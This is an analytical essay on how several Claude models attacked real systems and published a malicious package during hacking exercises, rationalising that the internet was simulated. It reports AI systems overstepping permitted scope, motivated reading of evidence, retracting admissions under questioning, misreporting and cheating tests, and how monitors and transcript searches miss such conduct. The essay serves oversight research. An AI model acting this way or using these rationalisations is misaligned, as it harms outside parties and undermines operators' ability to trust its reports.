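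In the invented rates used earlier, the ratios in favour of the real internet were 900 for a valid certificate, 0.5 for a reply that seemed too fast and 0.3 for a missing resource. Multiplied together, they favour the real internet by 135 to 1. An agent that starts from a 1% chance of a leak, the figure that suited a first odd moment, should end at about 58%, unsure but leaning towards the real internet. If a single proxy caused both the fast reply and the missing resource, those two cues count only once and the probability is higher.

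The research model instead concluded that it was in a "future-dated, hermetically sealed replica" of the internet. The date on its machines was June 2026, and it decided this date might not be real. The replica hypothesis fits the evidence badly. A crude simulation could easily lack a well-known file store, but it could not produce genuine certificates. A replica good enough to imitate the certificates would probably include the store. The hypothesis therefore requires a replica that is nearly perfect in one respect and careless in another, and replicas with both traits must be rarer than replicas with either one.

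The model then used this conclusion to interpret later replies. When a service enforced its usual rules, the model decided that the replica was faithful. It assumed that neighbouring machines on the network were other competitors' targets. About 600 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, saw that the machine it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and changed its mind.

Anthropic classified how the model had interpreted each piece of evidence during its testing. The model had treated 31% as signs of the real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the remaining 7%. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to a separate instance of the model, which treated 66% of the items as signs of the real internet.

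Anthropic also used resampling: restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, sometimes with edited evidence. When Anthropic replayed the period of testing, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

### How Mythos 5 kept its first belief

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions in a run of nearly 1,900, and it never systematically tested whether what it had reached was real. It correctly recognised that the machines built for the exercise were simulated, but then extended that belief to everything it could reach from them.

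The model came close once to recognizing that the internet was real. At action 81, it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups resembled that of the real internet. In the next action, it reasoned that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be an attack on outsiders and therefore unacceptable. Then it decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 believed early in the run that it was in a simulation because the year was 2026 and because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine. With the earlier invented rates, these two cues together favour a sealed test by only about 3 to 1, nearly all of it from the unfamiliar authorities. Later, Mythos 5 found many real internet domains and took them as signs of a very elaborate simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it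 called the scanners scripted actors in the exercise.

In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. This is a sensible reason to leave the question open when choosing between two technical methods, but the answer matters once a step could hurt strangers. Mythos 5 made none of the five remarks while considering a harmful action, but when it reached one, it did not seriously reconsider whether the internet was real.

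Anthropic compared Mythos 5's readings of the replies with those of separate instances, as it had for the research model. Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as a sign of the real internet in three places, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described the replies as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. The separate instances, which saw each reply alone, judged 79% of the replies likely to come from real systems.

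To see how the belief developed, Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which it acknowledged this possibility changed greatly.

| Point in the run | Share acknowledging possible real effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the plan, around action 70 | about 88% at its peak |
| Until about action 170 | about 60% |
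| By action 250 | about 15% |
| From then until the first compaction, around action 870 | 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including publication of the package | near 0% |
| After the second compaction, around action 1,690 | about 40%, then about 30% |

Compacting a model's context adds no new replies from the outside world. If Mythos 5's belief had depended only on the replies it had received, an accurate summary would have left the belief unchanged. But the first compaction removed nearly all of its remaining doubt, and the second brought some of it back. Its answers therefore seem to have depended heavily on how its record was worded. A model would behave this way if it treated its own earlier statement that "this is a simulation" as a finding, because it would count the same conclusion again each time it read the statement. Anthropic did not test that explanation directly.

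### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, it inserted a user message into the record shortly before harmful actions, reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45%, and with three in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

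An instruction does not become less valid after three turns, so a model that followed it consistently would stop equally often in each case. But the test may exaggerate how quickly reminders lose their effect in ordinary use. If the turns after the reminder came from the original recording, Mythos 5 wrote them without seeing any reminder. The edited record would then show the model ignoring an instruction, and a model continuing that record may keep ignoring it to stay consistent. A fairer test would insert the reminder, let the model write every later turn itself, and measure how often it went back to the forbidden systems.

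The result is also more directly about obedience than belief, because the reminder is not about whether the internet is real. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum contributed to the biased readings. This is plausible because in both cases the model gives more weight to its own recent text than to what others have told it. Anthropic could test the link further by inserting a reply that shows the internet is real, instead of a reminder, and checking whether its effect on the model's stated belief fades at a similar rate.

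### What the gaps in reading prove

The differences between 31% and 66%, and between 1% and 79%, may not be due to bias alone, because the separate instances were in a different situation from the models in the incidents. They had not seen the operator's statement that there was no internet access, had not spent hours on machines that really were simulated, and had no task under way. They also had to answer a direct question about the evidence, whereas the models in the incidents did not have to address it.

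The direct question explains part of the gap for the research model. If we count only the items it read as definitely real or definitely simulated, it read 45% of them as real, rather than 31%. The same correction hardly changes the result for Mythos 5, which chose the real internet in less than 2% of the actions where it took a side.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of judgement. The separate instances judged which hypothesis a reply favoured, which depends on the likelihood ratio. A model that calls a server simulated is stating a conclusion, which also depends on the prior. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its test leaks, and it receives a reply that favours the real internet by 10 to 1. It should now put the chance at about 1%. It would be right both to call the reply evidence for the real internet and to keep treating the server as probably simulated. Someone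 classifying its chain of thought could easily count this as reading the reply as simulated.

This defence gets weaker as replies accumulate. If 79 out of 100 independent replies each favour the real internet by only 1.2 to 1, and the other 21 each favour a simulation by the same amount, together they favour the real internet by about 39,000 to 1, enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Many of the replies it received must have had common causes, so together they would be weaker evidence than if they were independent, but an unbiased reader should still have moved a long way towards concluding that the internet was real. Mythos 5 instead became less willing to acknowledge that its actions might have real effects.

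The same calculation makes a weaker case against the research model, whose testing lasted only about 30 actions. If 20 pieces of evidence favoured the real internet and 10 favoured a simulation, each by 1.2 to 1, together they would favour the real internet by about 6 to 1. An agent that started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet was real would still be more than 99% confident of a simulation. If each piece had a ratio of 2 to 1, the same agent would end near 50%. The percentages depend only on the number of items on each side, so they can't show by themselves that the research model's conclusion was unreasonable. The certificates are better evidence of that, because one strong cue can outweigh many weak ones.

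The 75% figure from the replays makes it unlikely that the research model's mistake was a fluke. It does not identify the cause, because every replay started from the same record and would carry over a low prior, a misreading of the evidence or a bias toward finishing the task. The figure can't measure calibration either. The internet was real in the original run, so Anthropic would also have to replay some sealed tests to find out whether the model distinguishes the two cases.

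A Claude model may also have written the replies in these replays, as one did in Anthropic's other multi-step replays. If so, some of the 75% could reflect the model correctly detecting artificial text. Returning only the recorded replies would avoid this problem, but would work only as long as the model kept sending the same queries.

The incidents also cannot show how often Claude models make this mistake, because Anthropic found them by looking for break-ins. A model that noticed the leak and stopped would not have broken in. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or worse severity. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many models reached the internet in a supposedly sealed test and what each concluded, including those that did no harm.

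### Wrong prior, wrong likelihood or motivated reading

Three errors could have led the models to the same conclusion. A model with a wrong prior starts too confident that its test is sealed, though it may weigh each reply correctly. A model with a wrong likelihood misjudges how likely a given reply is in a sealed test or on the real internet. In motivated reading, the weight a model gives a reply depends on whether the reply would let it continue. The calculation for the research model's three cues, again with invented numbers, shows how the first two errors work.

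| Agent | Starting chance of the real internet | Combined likelihood ratio | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all three cues | 1% | 135 | 58% |
| Starts with too low a prior | 0.01% | 135 | 1.3% |
| Assumes any replica would have valid certificates | 1% | 0.15 | 0.15% |

A motivated agent could produce either of the last two rows. To detect the motive, researchers have to keep the evidence fixed and change what the agent stands to gain from its conclusion.

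A wrong prior probably contributed in both cases. The operator had said there was no internet access, and many of Claude's training environments are simulations. But a wrong prior only makes belief slow to change. Mythos 5's answers suggest that it became less inclined to believe the internet was real as evidence for this accumulated, which a wrong prior can't cause.

The clearest example of wrong likelihoods is Mythos 5's use of the date. These errors do not seem to come from a general inability to read such evidence, since separate instances judged most of the same replies correctly. Mythos 5 could also respond to strong cues during the run. Anthropic edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding clearer signs of a real system. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its conduct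 hardly changed.

The best evidence for motivated reading comes from experiments that changed the research model's options. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it read the evidence correctly, attacked nothing, and then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it found its target dead, the model gave up within four turns in every replay. This suggests that it had concluded that the internet was simulated partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop. But Anthropic did not report whether this option changed how the model read the certificates or the fast reply, which would have been a more direct test of motivated reading.

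Mythos 5's acknowledgement of possible harm was highest just after it committed to a plan, and fell steeply about 100 actions later. This delay does not fit the simple explanation that the model stopped seeing the risks as soon as it committed. It fits better with a gradual process in which the model kept writing that the internet was simulated and then relied on what it had written. This process need not involve a motive, although a motive could explain why the model first settled on "simulated" and not "real".

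Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express. One tool translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that something was real. Another tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic considers these results weak because the first tool can produce false statements and the second only scores single words. Using the same methods on the research model, Anthropic found little sign of hidden doubt during the original run. It did find one passage in which the model seemed to be constructing reasons to continue after establishing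 that its internet access was real.

The evidence in both cases suggests motivated reading but does not prove it. The research model at least ran tests, and it might have reached its conclusion mainly through a strong prior and uneven standards of evidence. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because it had far more evidence, ran no tests and updated in the wrong direction. Still, neither case shows that a model knew the truth and concealed it.

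Anthropic could separate the three errors with fairly simple additions to its experiments. It could give the separate instances the operator's statement to see how much of the gap comes from the prior. It could also ask them how probable each reply would be in a sealed test and on the real internet, which would reveal their likelihoods without involving the prior. To look for a motive, it could give two groups of models the same record, but tell one group that it will pass by reporting a leak and the other that it must find the flag. If the two groups read the same certificate differently, the difference must come from their goals.

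### Comparison across models

Anthropic tested whether other Claude models reason the same way. It built 12 simulated scenarios, such as a task that tempts a model to publish a malicious package or attack machines outside the permitted network. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In one example of severely biased reasoning, a model argued that the certificates should have been dated 2025 if the internet were real.

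| Model | Typical (median) score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, five models | about 5 to 7 | about 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 5 | about 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | about 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 did worse than the models closest to it but slightly better on average than the older ones, though its score varied widely from one run to the next. An unusual tendency to reason in a biased way therefore can't fully explain its incident. Mythos 5 might also have been more persistent or more able to carry out a long attack.

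Anthropic built the scenarios to elicit biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models. If it kept the scenarios that elicited the most bias from models it had already examined, models not used in that selection would tend to look better by comparison. The scenarios also really were simulations, so a model that concluded this was right even if its argument was bad, and a grader has to judge the argument separately from the conclusion. The scores are more convincing as evidence of a large improvement in the newest models than as an exact ranking.

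The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic added environments that teach appropriate boundaries, is better evidence about the cause because both versions of Mythos 5 started from the same partly trained model. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 with the added environments, but only to 4.1 in the released model. In some of these environments, an ordinary task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

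An environment of this kind does not obviously teach a model how often certificates are valid in sandboxes. If learning to accept failure improves how a model reads evidence, the bias probably came partly from its reluctance to fail. But the added environments were diverse, and some may have taught the model about evidence or boundaries in other ways. Anthropic did not report separate results for each kind.

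Anthropic left early versions of these environments out when it trained the released Mythos 5, because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. It also changed the rewards to discourage unnecessary questions, and its employees found the resulting model much more usable. These choices seem relevant to the incident, because an agent that is slower to give up and less inclined to ask for clarification has to resolve more doubts by itself.

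Milder biased reasoning also occurred during training. An automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued that it didn't have to follow it. Across five models, it flagged between about 2% and 4% of training episodes. In Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the most common argument, at 42%, was that the tests would not check for a violation. Only 0.5% of the arguments were claims that the situation was not real. This suggests that "it's only a simulation" was one excuse among many, and that Mythos 5 may have used it in the incident because the operator's statement made it readily available. But most of the other excuses were about rules, not facts, so the classifier could have grouped habits with different causes.

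### Outside investigation and later tests

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that run. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

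Two other METR publications on Anthropic are separate from this investigation, and neither independently checks the 31% and 66% figures or the replays. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal report of August 2026. The other, a report of 5 November, covers the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

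In November, Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that placed its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes with useful but forbidden resources outside them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused those resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

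Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newer models also said more often that they might be in a test, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. In the 2026 incidents, believing in a simulation had made attacks seem harmless, but here the models that most often suspected a test misbehaved least. They may have learned that a simulation does not excuse breaking the rules, or they may have been careful because they expected someone to grade them. Anthropic's researchers could not tell which. The difference would matter in a leaking test, where a model that is careful only when it suspects a grader might stop being careful once it correctly concludes that the internet is real.

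## How monitors should read an agent's answers

Anthropic worked out what Claude Mythos 5 seemed to believe partly by pausing its recorded run and asking it questions. A monitor that does this picks the moment, the wording and the audience (who the agent thinks will read the answer), and all three affect what the agent says. Anthropic found that the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

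### Moment and audience

How often Mythos 5 acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems varied greatly over the run, but depended less on what it had just done. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers immediately after dangerous actions and in 17% after other actions. Anthropic notes that collecting more answers at the same points would hardly make this comparison more precise, because answers from one point tend to resemble each other. A monitor that questions a hundred copies of an agent at one moment therefore learns very little about the rest of the run.

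The audience had a larger effect. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. But calling a question private may also hint that there is something to confess, which could make a model more willing to say yes whatever it believes.

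Asking both versions in a properly sealed test, where the right answer is no, would help separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm there in 3% of ordinary answers and 9% of private ones. An acknowledgement would then favour the real internet over a sealed test by 4.3 to 1 if the question was ordinary and by 3 to 1 if it was private. The private version would produce more correct answers, but each acknowledgement would be weaker evidence. The promise of privacy is also false if the monitor reads the answer, and models that learn this will probably stop believing it.

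Earlier questions can change later answers too. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire that measures how steeply someone discounts money they will receive later. An instruction to answer as if under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. To measure again, a monitor should therefore start a fresh copy of the agent from the same point as the first measurement.

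A monitor that asks an agent "Why haven't you finished?" could change the conduct it is trying to observe, though merely interrupting the agent may have little effect. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a workplace rule. Instructions to keep going until the task was finished raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. In one condition, software sent an agent a bare notice, labelled as not coming from the user, whenever it stopped. The notice made no significant difference to rule-breaking in 23 of 24 comparisons.

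### When the agent takes back its answer

When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

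The model received nothing from the network between the two answers, so it had no new evidence about the target. The second question pointed out a conflict between the model's answer and what it was doing. The model could resolve the conflict by changing either, and it usually changed its answer.

Anthropic concludes that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This may be too strong, because a model might have no settled probability until someone asks for one, and might work out a new one each time. In either case, the monitor should not treat the withdrawal as evidence that the target is simulated, or expect an agent to become more careful just because it has admitted a risk.

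### From belief to answer

An observation model for a server's reply describes how the server behaves in each situation. For an agent's answer, the monitor also has to consider what the agent believes:

P(answer | situation, question) = Σ P(belief | situation) × P(answer | belief, question)

The sum covers everything the agent might believe, and "question" includes the wording, the audience and the timing. If the monitor asks only when something looks wrong, its prior should already reflect that.

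Suppose, in an invented example, that agents conclude that the internet is real in 20% of leaking tests and, by mistake, in 2% of sealed ones. A monitor that thinks a leak is 10% likely asks an agent that always answers honestly whether the internet is real. A "yes" is ten times as likely if the test is leaking, so it raises the probability of a leak to about 53%. A "no" lowers it only to about 8%, because most agents in leaking tests also believe the internet is fake and say no.

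Suppose the agent is less candid, saying "yes" 90% of the time when it believes the internet is real and 5% of the time when it does not. A "yes" then raises the probability of a leak to only 27%, while a "no" still leaves it between 8% and 9%. Making this agent more honest would make a "yes" stronger evidence of a leak, but a "no" would be reassuring only if the agent were better at recognising leaks.

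The observation model also has to account for errors by the program that classifies the answers. Anthropic used language models for this and could not check all the classifications by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution about absolute rates. For illustration, if a grader wrongly counted 10% of denials as acknowledgements, measured rates of 13% and 27% would correspond to true rates of about 3% and 19%. Acknowledgement would still be more common in private, but nearly six times as common instead of about twice.

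### Leading questions

Claude Opus 4.7 believed that it had permission to attack a real company. When researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of answers and was unsure in the rest. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In the exchange that Anthropic published, it first gave a 95% probability that it was authorised, then said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a real production system.

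The concession was correct, but the second question had made the expected answer fairly clear. Its published version included what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission. To judge how strongly a concession indicates that an agent overstepped its permission, a monitor needs to know how often an agent that had permission would also concede. This table uses invented rates and assumes even odds that the agent overstepped.

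| Question | Admits it, having overstepped | Admits it, not having overstepped | Overstepped, after an admission | Overstepped, after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You had no permission, did you?" | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| "Who, if anyone, gave you permission?" | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| "You had permission, didn't you?" | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

Agreement with a leading question is weak evidence because many agents would agree whether or not the suggestion was true. An answer that goes against the lead is much stronger evidence, such as when an agent denies wrongdoing after the monitor has practically accused it, or admits wrongdoing after the monitor has offered it an excuse. The monitor could also ask separate copies of the agent questions that lead in opposite directions and see whether their answers differ.

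A monitor that asks who gave permission can also check the answer, because an agent that really has permission can cite its source and the operator can confirm it. An open question can reveal doubts that a "yes" hides. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. A monitor that had heard only that the model was authorised would not have known that the model saw a one in four chance that it was attacking an uninvolved business.

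Confessions of bias are similarly hard to interpret. The researchers told the internal research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of the real internet, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded this at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it went on to conclude that the environment was real.

Anthropic also asked several models about bias in three of the incident transcripts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged it in nearly every answer, whereas Mythos 5, asked about its own transcript, did so in only about 23%. Anthropic finds Mythos 5.1's forthright answers reassuring, but a model that agreed with every accusation would have done equally well. The result would be more convincing if the newer models also defended transcripts in which the reasoning was fair. The newer models were also judging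 other models' actions, and Anthropic cautions that they might answer differently about their own.

### How accurately models report their own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations, including one that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model estimated its rates of these behaviours in various situations, and the researchers compared these estimates with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates.

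| What the estimate was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

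The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they differed from one another. They also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". For harmful behaviours, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. A monitor may therefore get a better estimate by asking what an agent in this position would do.

Other comparisons show a similar gap. In *AgentHabit* (2026), fourteen models answered a questionnaire about their typical behaviour. In 96.4% of answers, they said they explicitly admit mistakes when correcting themselves, but they did so in only 22.9% of cases in actual tasks. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing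 that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its scope. This can be consistent, but a promise not to attack real systems offers little protection when the agent also decides which systems are real.

An agent should find it easier to report what it has just done, because the record is usually still in its context. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review, then checked the reports against the agents' tool records. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

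Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs (53%), did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Even if every agent that covered all the files said so, the claim would be less than twice as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one, and at most 47% of such claims would be true. An admission of a gap is probably much better evidence, since an agent has little reason to invent one.

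Reports can also mislead without containing anything false. Ozer and Nti gave models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Two Claude models never cheated, but five other models did in 467 episodes. These models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of those episodes but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%. Many reports said only that all the tests passed, which was true.

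Disclosure varied greatly between models. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84% of its cheating episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 18%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none. GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen no shortcuts in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, no model cheated, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of 280 episodes. The models could evidently recognise and describe the conflict, so a clear instruction may improve honesty more than asking a clever question afterwards.

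Kimi K3 cheated in 26 of 60 episodes when told that a human auditor would review every file change, and in 57 of 60 without this notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not cheat noticeably less when given the notice, but it thought about detection more often in the episodes where it cheated.

Lee and colleagues found that the rule-breaking agents they studied often left the violations out of their final reports. In 87 of the 98 violations that a judging model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

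A monitor can learn very little from what a report omits. In the 5,115 sessions covered by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents reported on average only 9.4% of their actions. If deletions are typical of other actions, a report will mention no deletion about 91% of the time when the agent made one, and 100% of the time when it didn't. These rates are so close that the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that the agent deleted nothing. Agents may report important actions more often than this, or embarrassing ones less often, so the monitor should ask about deletions directly and then check the files.

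### Evidence the agent did not supply

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistaken view of its situation. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. The monitor caught the research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate an alarm from either, but this would produce more false alarms.

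If an agent thinks its environment is simulated, it will probably say so in its reasoning, its answers and its final report. A monitor that has read them may agree. All of these depend on the agent's one belief, so the operator should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. A firewall log that shows traffic leaving the test network is independent evidence, because the firewall would record the traffic whatever the agent believed. A connection test that the operator runs from the same machine is also independent.

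For ordinary work reports, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice from Hasan and Biswas to tie each status report to command records, file changes and checks of the environment. These records show what the agent did more reliably than which system it reached, because a command looks the same whether the server is real or simulated. The operator also has to keep the records where the agent cannot change them. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation found faked tool calls in about 7% of transcripts.

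### Searching transcripts

Even an accurate transcript shows only one way a run could have gone. After its first review, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped eventually if its decisions were fairly independent, because a small chance of stopping at each one adds up, but it might have continued indefinitely if they were closely linked.

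Monitors also have to find the transcripts worth reading, because even a skilled reviewer cannot recognise a break-in in a transcript they never see. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident, which came to light only in August, after Anthropic began assembling transcripts for METR.

The later search covered about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those.

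To estimate how often incidents occur from such a search, researchers need to know its *sensitivity*, the share of real incidents that it finds. In an invented example, a company searches one million transcripts. The first stage passes on 90% of incidents, and the second recognises 80% of those, so the search finds 72% overall. People then check each case and remove false alarms. If 18 incidents remain, the best estimate of the true number is 18 / 0.72 = 25, or one in 40,000 transcripts. Given chance variation alone, the rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 40 per million. If the true sensitivity were 36%, the estimate would double to 50.

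Anthropic's later search found all four known incidents, but this is only weak evidence that the search is sensitive. A search that finds only half of all incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen, if it found each one independently. The known incidents may also be unusually easy to find, since people or programs had already found them. The second stage also relied on Claude, which might overlook incidents in which another Claude model argued persuasively that nothing was real. It did recognise the Mythos 5 incident, which is somewhat reassuring.

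Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would be an impractical way to show that the search missed few incidents. The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, so there could still be some 470,000 incidents. To show that there were fewer than ten, they would have to read about 140 million transcripts. A more practical method is to plant artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, although the result would apply only to incidents that resemble the planted ones.

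Even a perfect search would give a rate only for the transcripts it covered. The seven runs in the four incidents were about one in every 69 million transcripts in the larger search. But that collection included training episodes and evaluations unrelated to hacking, and many of those runs probably had no way to reach an outside system, so the figure does not measure how likely a Claude model is to attack someone when given a hacking task and an open connection.

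## How to act while the situation is uncertain

An agent usually has to choose its next step before it can tell whether its situation is real. Claude Mythos 5 continued after estimating a 5% chance that its target was real. Whether 5% is low enough to continue depends on how much harm the step would do if the target were real.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose an action is worth b if the setting is simulated and costs L if it is real, and doing nothing is worth zero. If P is the probability that the setting is real, the expected value of acting is

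(1 − P) × b − P × L

This is positive only if

P < b / (b + L)

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the agent should act whenever the setting is probably simulated. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the agent should act only when the probability that the setting is real is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The ratio of 1,000 is invented, but it doesn't seem extreme for publishing a malicious package, where the benefit is one solved exercise and the harm falls on strangers.

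| Chance that the setting is real | Largest harm at which acting still breaks even |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3b |
| 10% | 9b |
| 5% | 19b |
| 1% | 99b |
| 0.1% | 999b |

If L = 1,000b, acting at a probability of 5% loses about 49b on average, and acting at 1% loses about 9b. When Anthropic challenged Mythos 5, the model fell back on an estimate of 1–2%, but even that would have been high enough to rule out publishing the package.

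Mythos 5 also answered that it was only registering a throwaway account, which was not the harmful act itself. L is indeed small for a registration, but an agent that checks each step separately can reach the harmful step with most of the work done and a habit of continuing. An agent should therefore apply the threshold to the whole plan before starting.

The same formula applies to permission if P is the probability that the owner has not agreed. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated, on average, a 25% probability that its target was an unrelated real company. At 25%, attacking makes sense only if the harm to that company would be less than three times the value of finding the flag.

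With a threshold this low, some disputes about the right prior don't change the decision. The agent that had lost count of its queries could defend either 10% or 53%, and both are too high for it to take the action. An agent that knows its operator has replayed its current moment 100 times has a 1 in 101 chance of being in the original run, which is also too high. That chance would fall below the threshold only with more than 1,000 replays.

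Even if an agent can hardly ever be 99.9% sure of anything, it can still take most actions, because L is small for them. Reading a file or running a program on its own machine does little damage in any setting, so the agent can do these things without first working out which setting it is in.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether, when an agent puts the chance that a setting is real at 0.1%, such settings are real 0.1% of the time. To find out, an operator would need thousands of cases in which the agent gave that figure, and would have to know whether each setting was real. If 1% of them were, an agent that followed the formula would still lose an average of 9b each time it acted.

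### When another query helps

For the chance of a real setting to fall from 10% to 0.1%, the odds have to fall from 1:9 to 1:999, so the agent needs evidence that favours a simulation by 111 to 1. Starting from 5%, it needs about 53 to 1, and from 1%, about 10 to 1.

For this decision, a query is worth making only if some possible reply would change what the agent does. In the earlier example of a probe to an outside server, the invented probabilities of an answer were 0.9 in a real setting and 0.3 in a simulated one. An answer makes a real setting more likely. Silence favours a simulation by 7 to 1, which lowers a 10% probability of a real setting to about 1.6%. The agent should hold back in either case, so the probe can't help it choose.

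Sending more probes may not help. Silence from three servers would favour a simulation by 343 to 1 if they failed independently, but one broken connection could silence all three. If real connections are down 5% of the time, silence can't favour a simulation by more than 20 to 1, however many servers the agent probes, and it can't lower the agent's probability that the situation is real below about 0.6%.

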